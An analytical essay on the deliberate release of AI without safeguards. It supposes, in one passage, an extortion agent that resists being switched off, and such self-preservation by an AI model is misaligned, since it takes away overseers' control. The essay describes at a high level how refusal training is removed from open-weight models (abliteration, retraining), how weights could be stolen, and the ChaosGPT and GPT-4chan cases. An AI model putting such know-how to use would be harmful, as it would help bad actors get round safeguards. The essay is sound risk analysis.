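# The risk that someone deliberately releases a powerful AI without safeguards

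## What the scenario is and how it could come about

In a deliberate release of an AI without safeguards, a person, company, criminal group or state that intends harm, or does not care whether harm follows, obtains a capable AI system with no safeguards against harmful work, then uses it or sets it loose. People usually compare this to computer viruses, which are also written on purpose and which a whole industry works to contain, so one might expect defenders with their own AI to contain a malicious AI in the same way. How such a system comes to exist matters a great deal because it largely determines how many people can have one.

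An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on enormous amounts of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its own service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include the training data and code. The important threshold for this scenario is the public release of the weights. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, whether closed or open.

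An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, includes a test in which an agent has to work its way through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

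In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a program trusting a file it should have checked. An exploit is a program or input that uses the flaw. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was level with Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into attacks, according to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026. A patch is the software publisher's fix for a flaw, and the patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and users installing it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched.

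### Safeguards, and what is left of them after a download

Safeguards are the measures that stop an AI system from helping to cause harm. A closed service has layers of safeguards, most of which run outside the model, on the developer's servers.

| Safeguard | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | Comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
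| Filters on input and output | Separate programs block harmful requests and answers | Users can switch them off or never install them |
| Monitoring | The developer watches accounts for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer turns customers away or closes their accounts | There are no accounts to close |
| Correction and withdrawal | The developer fixes the model or takes it offline | Existing copies keep working |

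*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats customer checks, input and output limits, and oversight of deployment as safeguards that all require the developer to control the interface between user and model. A developer who releases the model's weights openly gives up that control and so loses these safeguards. Refusal training remains, but UK AISI describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

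In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could only have published a better version and hoped that people would switch. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that users have retrained to disable safeguards. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better than other safeguards once the weights are released. This seems to work for keeping whole fields of science out of a model but poorly for getting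 a model to refuse requests, and nobody yet knows how far it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

Users can also sometimes bypass a closed model's safeguards with a cleverly worded request, called a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites hundreds of jailbreaks that the nonprofit Far.ai found in closed models from xAI and Google. But these users still depend on the developer's service, and the developer can notice the jailbreak, fix the vulnerability and cancel the account. That makes jailbreaks unreliable for anything that has to run for weeks.

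### Three routes

A developer could train a model from scratch and never add safeguards. This is the expensive route. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND, an American research institute, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, along with thousands of years of processor time for GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These costs and the need for specialists to run the training limit the candidates to states and large companies. Know-how could lower the cost, and it is hard to keep secret. Some of it can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen, according to RAND's 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

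Anyone who can afford a frontier model can leave out the safeguards at no extra cost. Some developers already keep such versions for legitimate work. Baptista and Chen, for example, describe Mythos as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. A developer can also release a weakly guarded model without bad intentions. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

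**Changing a downloaded model.** In this route, somebody else has paid for the training, and safeguard removal means altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses. One common form is called abliteration, a term that *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) brought into the discussion of terrorist misuse. According to a second-hand account by Coinlive, the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice used public tools on models from Meta, Google and others, and needed less than ten minutes and no special hardware. For the much larger GLM-5.3, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200. A single blog post is weak evidence for that figure, but even if it is off by a factor of ten, this route would still be several thousand times cheaper than the first.

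Running the resulting model takes a lot of memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, while a good home computer has perhaps 32 or 64. Most people would have to rent machines, which is cheap. Based on the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated the cost of one long attempt at its simulated network at $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker who rents is again dealing with a company that might notice something, though the company can't necessarily see what the model on the rented machines is doing.

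The skill required is harder to estimate. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects attackers to download GLM-5.2 and build the tools they used to buy from other criminals. Another interviewee was more doubtful, saying that the skill needed to use AI at great scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

Someone could steal a closed frontier model instead of paying to train one or waiting for an open-weight equivalent. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribed staff, physical entry and tampering with suppliers. It sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-equipped state services. Eight of the methods are probably open only to the top two classes, but criminal syndicates or a disgruntled employee might manage the other thirty somewhere. The experts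 disagreed about a good deal but were broadly worried about insiders.

A thief who has stolen a model's weights needs little else to use them. According to RAND, the thief must know the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and have the computing power to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The size of the file offers some protection, since a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice than the theft of a document.

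RAND cites two models whose weights leaked online, one from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of outright weight theft up to December 2025. This is only slightly reassuring, because the national security experts RAND consulted said that the great majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public.

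### A tool in someone's hands, and an agent left to run

A person with such a system can use it in two different ways. The first is as a tool. The person asks for a phishing message, malicious code or an explanation, then decides what to do with the answer. In this case, the person's time, skill and nerve limit the harm, and an arrest ends it.

The second is to give an agent a harmful goal and leave it to run unsupervised. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, lists this as a separate malicious use, in which people could intentionally create "rogue AIs with dangerous goals". Human attention would no longer limit how much the AI can do, and arresting the person responsible may change nothing if the agent is still running on machines that nobody has found. But the agent has to be good enough to recover from its own mistakes, because no one is there to correct it. This takes far more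 capability than writing a convincing email, so showing that a model is dangerous as a tool is not enough to show that it would be dangerous as an agent.

Neither use is the same as misalignment, the problem that most AI safety research has focused on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) defines misuse and misalignment by what the developer intended. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, while in misalignment, the AI does something it knows the developer did not intend. These definitions fit a closed service well but fit this scenario less well, because someone who trains a harmful model on purpose is its developer, and a model that obeys them is aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for making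 AI follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make AI more reliably obey whoever controls it.

A release without safeguards can also be an accident. In 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude's hacking skills without the usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. It had told the model that the test was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the open internet. This counts as an accident because nobody wished harm on anyone outside.

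In the mixed case, a malicious releaser loses control of the AI. Suppose a gang sets an agent to extort money, and the agent works out that it can collect more if the gang cannot switch it off. The Center for AI Safety expects this kind of trouble wherever people deploy powerful AI with ambitious goals and little supervision, because money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. The resulting harm differs from what the releaser intended and may be larger. People who remove safeguards are also unlikely to spend months checking how the model behaves when unmonitored.

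### The early warnings

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was among the first to treat malice as its own category of AI risk. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies dangerous AI by whether it becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause is deliberate action, a mistake, the environment (such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit) or the system's own development. Training a harmful model belongs under deliberate action before deployment. Stealing a finished model or removing its safeguards belongs under deliberate action after deployment, where Yampolskiy already foresaw off-the-shelf AI to which a buyer would "just add goals".

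Yampolskiy argued that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can deliberately include every fault that others introduce by accident. He thought critics who dismissed AI risk as a side effect of poor engineering had no answer to this case, because the designer intends the harm. His argument holds only if malicious designers are as capable as careless ones. If frontier laboratories build the strongest systems and malicious people have weaker ones, the worst accident could still do more harm than the worst deliberate act. The argument therefore depends on the size of that gap, which his taxonomy leaves open. *The AI risk repository* (2024) used the taxonomy as the starting point for classifying AI risks by cause.

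A year later, Pistono and Yampolskiy's *Unethical Research* (2016) listed eleven groups that might do such a thing, including militaries, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, suicidal people and unethical AI safety researchers in need of funding. It deliberately left out design details that could help an attacker. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought a malevolent project would benefit most from the absence of any oversight board and from closed, proprietary code, which would let a group work unobserved. Their concern about secrecy fits awkwardly with the debate ten years later, which is about downloadable models, but they also considered open code. They wrote that it might let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, while also giving more people the chance to find and repair faults. They did not know how to resolve this trade-off.

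*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) shifted the subject from evil machines to ordinary attackers using AI. The report, which had 26 authors and drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford, counted as malicious any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". It excluded accidents and considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. The authors expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, and so open them to more people, to make new attacks possible, and to make attacks in general more precise and harder to trace. Their examples included automated hacking, drone swarms and tailored propaganda. They analysed whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run but did not reach a conclusion.

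### Two early cases

In May 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, downloaded GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it further on millions of posts from /pol/, a board known for racism and extremism on the anonymous forum 4chan. The new model, GPT-4chan, wrote like the board's users. In June Kilcher let it post there by itself without telling anyone what it was, and users took days to identify it as a bot. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The site first restricted access to the model and then disabled access. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the experiment.

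Kilcher wanted to see what would happen, so GPT-4chan is more a case of indifference to harm than of malice. The damage stayed small because the model could only write posts, and it wrote them on a forum already full of similar ones.

In the spring of 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer created ChaosGPT by giving AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity. AutoGPT is a free program that makes a language model split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with web searches and files. The agent got no further than gathering material on nuclear weapons, posting hostile messages on Twitter and, according to the Center for AI Safety, recruiting other AIs.

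AutoGPT agents at the time invented facts, built on their own errors and repeated the same subtask endlessly, and every step cost money. ChaosGPT had the malicious goal and the freedom to act that GPT-4chan lacked, but it was very bad at planning. It also ran on a closed model through a paid account that OpenAI could have cancelled at any time.

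## Arguments about whether defensive AI could contain a malicious one

ChaosGPT was one attempt with a bad tool. The case for alarm is about what happens when many people can make such an attempt with a good one. It has three premises:

1. Many people and groups will have access to an AI that could help them cause mass harm.
2. A few of them will want to cause it.
3. One success is enough.

The conclusion is that somebody will eventually succeed, even if almost everyone is harmless and almost every attempt fails. Most of the disagreement is about a fourth premise that the argument needs but people often leave out, which is that defenders will not stop every attempt.

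### How small chances add up

Suppose that N actors have access and that each has the same small probability p of causing a catastrophe. Each one fails to cause it with probability 1 − p. If the actors' results are independent of one another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 actors and a p of 0.1%, this comes to about 63%. With the same p, it is 9.5% for 100 actors and above 99.9% for 10,000. Nobody has measured the number of actors or p, so these figures are only illustrative.

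Most attempts would presumably fail harmlessly, but p already accounts for that, because it is the probability that an actor tries to cause mass harm multiplied by the probability that the attempt works. If 1% of the 1,000 actors try and a tenth of their attempts work, p is 0.1%, as above. If only one attempt in a hundred works, p falls to 0.01%, and the probability that at least one actor succeeds falls from 63% to 9.5%. With ten times as many actors, it would return to 63%.

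Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the kind of attack the actors all hope for is impossible, and a 10% chance that it is possible and works for 1% of them. The average p is still 0.1%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe drops to about 10%. The expected number of catastrophes is still one, but there would be either about ten or none.

Defenders may also learn from failed attempts. If every failure cuts the next actor's chance of success by 1% of its value, the total chance that any attempt succeeds stays just under 10% however many people try. Attackers can learn too, since a near miss may show the next group what to fix.

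### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls (beneficial technologies) and some grey ones, and he asks whether the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks this was lucky, because nobody knew beforehand that a bomb would require such materials.

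Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

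Of the types of vulnerability Bostrom describes, Type 1 is the closest to the release of an AI without safeguards. In Type 1, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that devastation is extremely likely, because of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

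So the third premise, that one success is enough, holds for some technologies but not others. The risk is much lower if more than one success is needed. If 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%, but the chance of three or more is 8% and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. An AI that lets one person start a pandemic is therefore much more dangerous than one that lets one person shut down a hospital network, even if equally many people have it.

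Reducing the number of people who want mass harm would lower the risk by a smaller proportion. In the formula, halving the 1,000 actors lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5% or 10% of Type 1 risk, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many willing attackers a new technology would require. If that number is equally likely to fall in any of five orders of magnitude, halving the residual changes the outcome in about 6% of cases.

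Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking or other commonly cited means. This is a fair objection to any claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker against Bostrom's own claim, because a black ball might appear without any such trend beforehand.

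According to Bostrom, a vulnerability can also close when a protective technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, so he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. Where none exists, he thinks only extremely effective preventive policing would work. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that an AI monitors in real time, and he barely discusses the objections to such surveillance.

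### Bengio's argument

Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, makes a similar argument specifically about AI. Bengio, the computer scientist who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The argument starts from two hypotheses:

- Human brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle have human-level intelligence.
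- A computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies learn and read far more than any person.

Bengio concludes that once the principles behind superintelligence are known, somebody could build a superintelligent system with goals of its own, since developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people, and researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that.

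Bengio raises the objection that a rogue AI could be possible without anyone ever building one. He replies that the fastest route is a person who builds one on purpose, out of hatred, a sense of injustice or a psychotic episode. Such people already exist, but the harm they do is limited because they are rare and generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI would remove the second limit. A nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise and destroys one city, whereas somebody with a rogue AI could ask it to find ways of killing everyone.

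Bengio shares Bostrom's worry but rejects surveillance of every citizen because he expects a government with that much power to focus on keeping it. He prefers treaties, safety research, better mental health care and less inequality. The last two might reduce the number of people who want to cause mass harm, but Bostrom estimates that even halving that number would remove only a small part of the risk.

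However, the argument that one rogue AI would cause a catastrophe has a large gap because it leaves out what everyone else's AI would be doing. A superintelligent system would have an overwhelming advantage over humans alone, but it might have none in a world with thousands of comparable systems, most of them working for people who want to stay alive.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, made the best-known case for this second picture. He usually argues that AI systems will have no wish to dominate because nobody will give them one. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo asked him what would happen if somebody deliberately gave an AI that wish. LeCun answered that "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones. He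 compared the good AIs to police and armies.

LeCun claimed only that the good AIs would be smarter. Defenders could also benefit from greater numbers and more computing power, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) explains how in the case of computer security. Far more people defend systems than attack them, so a trick that one defender discovers soon reaches the others, often automatically. Defenders can also buy as much memory and processing power as they can afford, while an intruder has to run its AI on the victim's machines or keep sending data to a server elsewhere, either of which may reveal the intrusion. This advantage in computing power applies only on the defender's own network. An attacker can search freely available code for flaws on its own computers, using as much computing power as it can afford.

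A more general argument is that a well-behaved AI can copy any strategy a malicious one could use, so with more resources it should win. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, named this the strategy-stealing assumption. It is plausible when both sides are competing for the same thing, such as money or influence, but much less so when one side only wants destruction, because releasing a second pathogen would not undo the release of the first.

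Being smarter may not be enough either. Lohn imagines a superior defender that finds and closes a million ways into a system, and an inferior attacker that finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker gets in. If the defender has closed 99.9% of all the ways in, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of them all, the chance that at least one is still open is again 63%. But if a smarter AI finds everything that a weaker one finds, the attacker has no way in. Whether LeCun is right about computer security depends heavily on how many of the attacker's ways in the defender also finds.

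### Laws, borders and the first move

Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were freely downloadable. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons while the police keep their legal monopoly. His example shows that the monopoly can survive widespread weapons, but guns are a poor comparison because one person with a gun can kill dozens of people, and the police usually arrive after some of them are dead.

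The law also restricts what defenders can do. Whoever runs a defensive AI answers to the courts, so the AI cannot legally break into a stranger's computer to delete a malicious agent, or take over machines in another country to get more processing power. A malicious AI can do both, and can pay for its activities with stolen money. But lawful defenders have open access to data centres, money they need not hide, staff, and the cooperation of banks and governments, all of which a fugitive program lacks. A state can also give its police or army wider powers, or let companies strike back. Lohn thinks society might grant companies more freedom if AI attacks became much harder to stop. Wider powers would be dangerous too, because people would want to steal or misuse an AI that was authorised to break into any computer.

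Another objection is that defenders have to protect every area at once. Excellent network security does little good if the malicious AI turns to biological weapons, or persuades a person to do what it cannot. More layers of protection help only if an attack has to pass through them. The campaign group PauseAI adds in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* that a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. It concludes that nobody should build such AI.

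Layered defenses help a good deal within a single field. An attack on a computer network usually has many stages, and a mistake at any stage can expose it. If an intruder has a 90% chance of passing each of ten stages unnoticed, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. But over ten independent attempts, it has an almost 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Defenders therefore need to learn from the early failed attempts or use them to trace the attacker.

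The hardest objection to answer is that the safest time to stop a malicious AI is before anyone switches it on, when its owner may have done nothing illegal and nobody else may know that it exists. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives this need for prevention as one of several reasons why powerful, friendly AIs would often fail to protect the world. The others are that attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the friendly AIs enough to give them the freedom they need, and defenders have limited resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would suffice. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI (AI with general abilities like a human's), or relying on friendly AIs that would not let humans correct them.

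Even much weaker defensive systems are hard to trust. Lohn notes that attackers can deceive AI models, and that a defensive agent with the power to wipe computers or cut connections could do an attacker's work if tricked. An organisation can require human approval for drastic steps, but this slows its response, and an attacker who does not care about collateral damage faces no such delay.

Defenders do adjust to new threats. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* argues that better weapons for assassins need not lead to more presidents being killed, because the Secret Service responds with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. The same should apply to assassination by drone. This argument is convincing for one extremely valuable person who is a known target, but it is hard to protect eight billion people this way, and defenders may adjust only after the first disaster.

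History does not clearly settle the question either. Deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend, which the blogger Tabarrok took as a sign that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure this balance. If attack became much cheaper and everyone spent twice as much on protection, deaths could stay the same.

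### When more effort on both sides helps defenders

Scholars of war use the term offence-defence balance for the relative ease of attacking and defending. A traditional rule of thumb is that an invading army needs three soldiers for each defender. Strategists are wary of saying that a technology always favours attack or defence, and *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives the example of anti-missile systems, which are defensive but can make war more likely.

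*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase in many cases helps attackers first and defenders later. This is useful for thinking about AI because giving everyone a better tool for finding software flaws is much like giving everyone more staff to look for them.

Their model of computer attacks is simple. A system has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. Each side's discoveries are a random selection, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, known as zero-days. The expected number is

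min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws in the system, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if both sides make equal effort | If the defender makes twice the attacker's effort | If the attacker makes twice the defender's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
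| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search harder for flaws, the attacker at first finds more that the defender has missed, because the two rarely find the same ones. Once each side has found about half the flaws, further effort by both reduces that number, because the defender misses fewer. If the defender finds every flaw, the attacker gains nothing by searching harder. A defender with twice the attacker's resources does better throughout, but finding all the flaws protects it more. This is difficult in large systems. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect less than one zero-day (a flaw the defender hasn't found) only when each side finds about 999 of them.

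Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be safe there; with enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point; with less investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps; and an attack that fails at every point must fail overall. Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and get in one another's way. If so, adding missiles on both sides would help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so their hopeful long-run result may not apply to biology.

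Even in software the conditions may not hold. In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice the patch gap leaves many users exposed to publicly known flaws. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, yet AI is helping people write a great deal of new code. Defenders could benefit if both sides use similar AI tools, because they may then find the same flaws, leaving the attacker with fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but they expected it to favour defenders decisively in the long run, provided defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

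### Lohn's eighteen arguments

A model like this isolates one mechanism, whereas Lohn collected the arguments that other writers had made about computer attacks in general, nine for each side. The arguments in the table below are not matched in pairs.

| Said to favour defenders | Said to favour attackers |
|---|---|
| They design their own networks | One success is enough |
| They can limit the possible damage in advance | They choose the victim |
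| They can watch their own networks | They choose the moment |
| They can supply their own computing power | They choose the goal |
| Attackers must get past every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders must keep systems running |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk retaliation | The same weaknesses recur in many products |
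| Attacking is mostly illegitimate | Many systems depend on a few components |

Lohn asked how AI would change each argument at different levels of ability, from the assistants of early 2025 to systems beyond any human expert. Many of the effects could help either attackers or defenders. AI could let a small water company configure its network as well as a large bank does, and the small company might become the harder target because it has fewer machines to protect. But AI could encourage operators to remove the manual controls they would need after an attack. If a handful of AI models write most of the world's code, the same mistake may turn up everywhere, although developers could tell the models to vary their work.

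An attack has several stages, so AI will not make the whole attack fast if one of them stays slow. Defenders are also slowed by testing and installing patches, which usually takes longer than writing them because a faulty update can bring down the systems it is meant to protect. Lohn therefore thinks that AI could help defenders more by speeding up testing than by writing patches faster. Where approvals and purchasing rules cause the delay, faster technology benefits attackers more, because they usually have less bureaucracy than their targets.

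Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence, and calls the individual assessments preliminary. That is reasonable for computer conflict as a whole, where "advantage" can refer to cost, damage, coercion or stolen information. For the deliberate release of a malicious AI, the narrower question is whether anyone can cause a catastrophe before others stop it. Defenders could lose thousands of small fights a year and still prevent a catastrophe, or fail to prevent one despite winning nearly every fight.

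### What only evidence can settle

The number of people with access depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones and what it costs to run them. p depends on what a model can still do without its safeguards, whether an agent can complete a long attack or copy itself without help, and how much it helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. If criminals mostly want money and states mostly want secrets, few of those with access will try to cause a catastrophe, though they may still cause one by accident.

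To assess the defense, researchers need to measure whether similar AI systems find the same flaws, how quickly users install patches, and whether failed attacks make later ones harder. Biology needs separate measurements because defenders cannot protect human bodies as quickly as they can patch software. For software, the longest record of defenders learning from repeated attacks comes from computer worms and antivirus programs.

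## What computer viruses and antivirus programs teach

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs and runs whenever somebody runs one of them. A worm is a complete program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Nobody can recall a virus or worm once it is out, and the same is true of an AI model that people have downloaded. Decades of figures show how far such attacks spread and how quickly defenders reacted.

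### Four worms

On 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. The worm spread by exploiting flaws in widely used programs and guessing passwords, and at its height it affected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines. It contained no instructions to damage anything, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until many were too overloaded to work.

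Spafford, who fought the worm at Purdue University, gives an hour-by-hour account of the response in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*. Programmers at Berkeley published a first remedy within 12 hours of the worm's discovery, but its patch closed only one of the ways in, so machines at Purdue that had installed it were reinfected. Some sites had disconnected from the internet for safety, which slowed the spread of the fixes. A warning that Spafford emailed at 8:18 a.m. took almost 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland. Even so, most machines were back online within a week. A court later sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,500.

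The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. The worm slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic clogged its network connections, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer study by the same researchers, puts the number of infected machines at 75,000 or more.

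Many administrators blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast for people. They were lucky that the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed for anything important. Blocking it relieved the networks but saved hardly any machines, since almost every vulnerable one was already infected. Microsoft had published a fix about six months earlier. Slammer, like Morris's worm, carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. Moore and colleagues expected far worse from a similar worm built to do damage.

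WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Microsoft had published a fix in March, according to Penningtons' *The National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, a law firm's commentary. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that NHS Digital, the technology agency of the English health service (NHS), had sent out critical alerts in March and April, but every infected NHS organisation was still running unpatched or outdated versions of Windows. NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 hospital trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

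WannaCry infected 34 trusts and locked them out of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption without being infected, in some cases because they had shut down their own email as a precaution. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The worm had a kill switch: before locking a machine, it tried to contact a web domain, and it did nothing further if it got an answer. It stopped locking machines that evening because a security researcher had registered the domain.

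NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Like WannaCry, it used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in April. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how Russian military intelligence planted NotPetya in tax software used by most companies in Ukraine. It spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had kept no way to unlock the files.

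A fix for the stolen exploit existed, but it did not fully protect the machines that had it. NotPetya could enter one unpatched machine, collect passwords from its memory and use them to log in to patched machines, so a single neglected computer could expose a whole network. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days.

Estimates of the damage from NotPetya vary widely. Fortune (2017) reported in August that Cyence, a firm that measures cyber risk for insurers, put it at $850 million. The eight large companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported combined losses of about $1.8 billion, and their customers lost a further $7.3 billion because deliveries and services stopped. These sums leave out every company in Ukraine, where the attack hit hardest. The American government estimated the total damage at $10 billion, which looks plausible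 and possibly low.

### How defences developed, and what got past them

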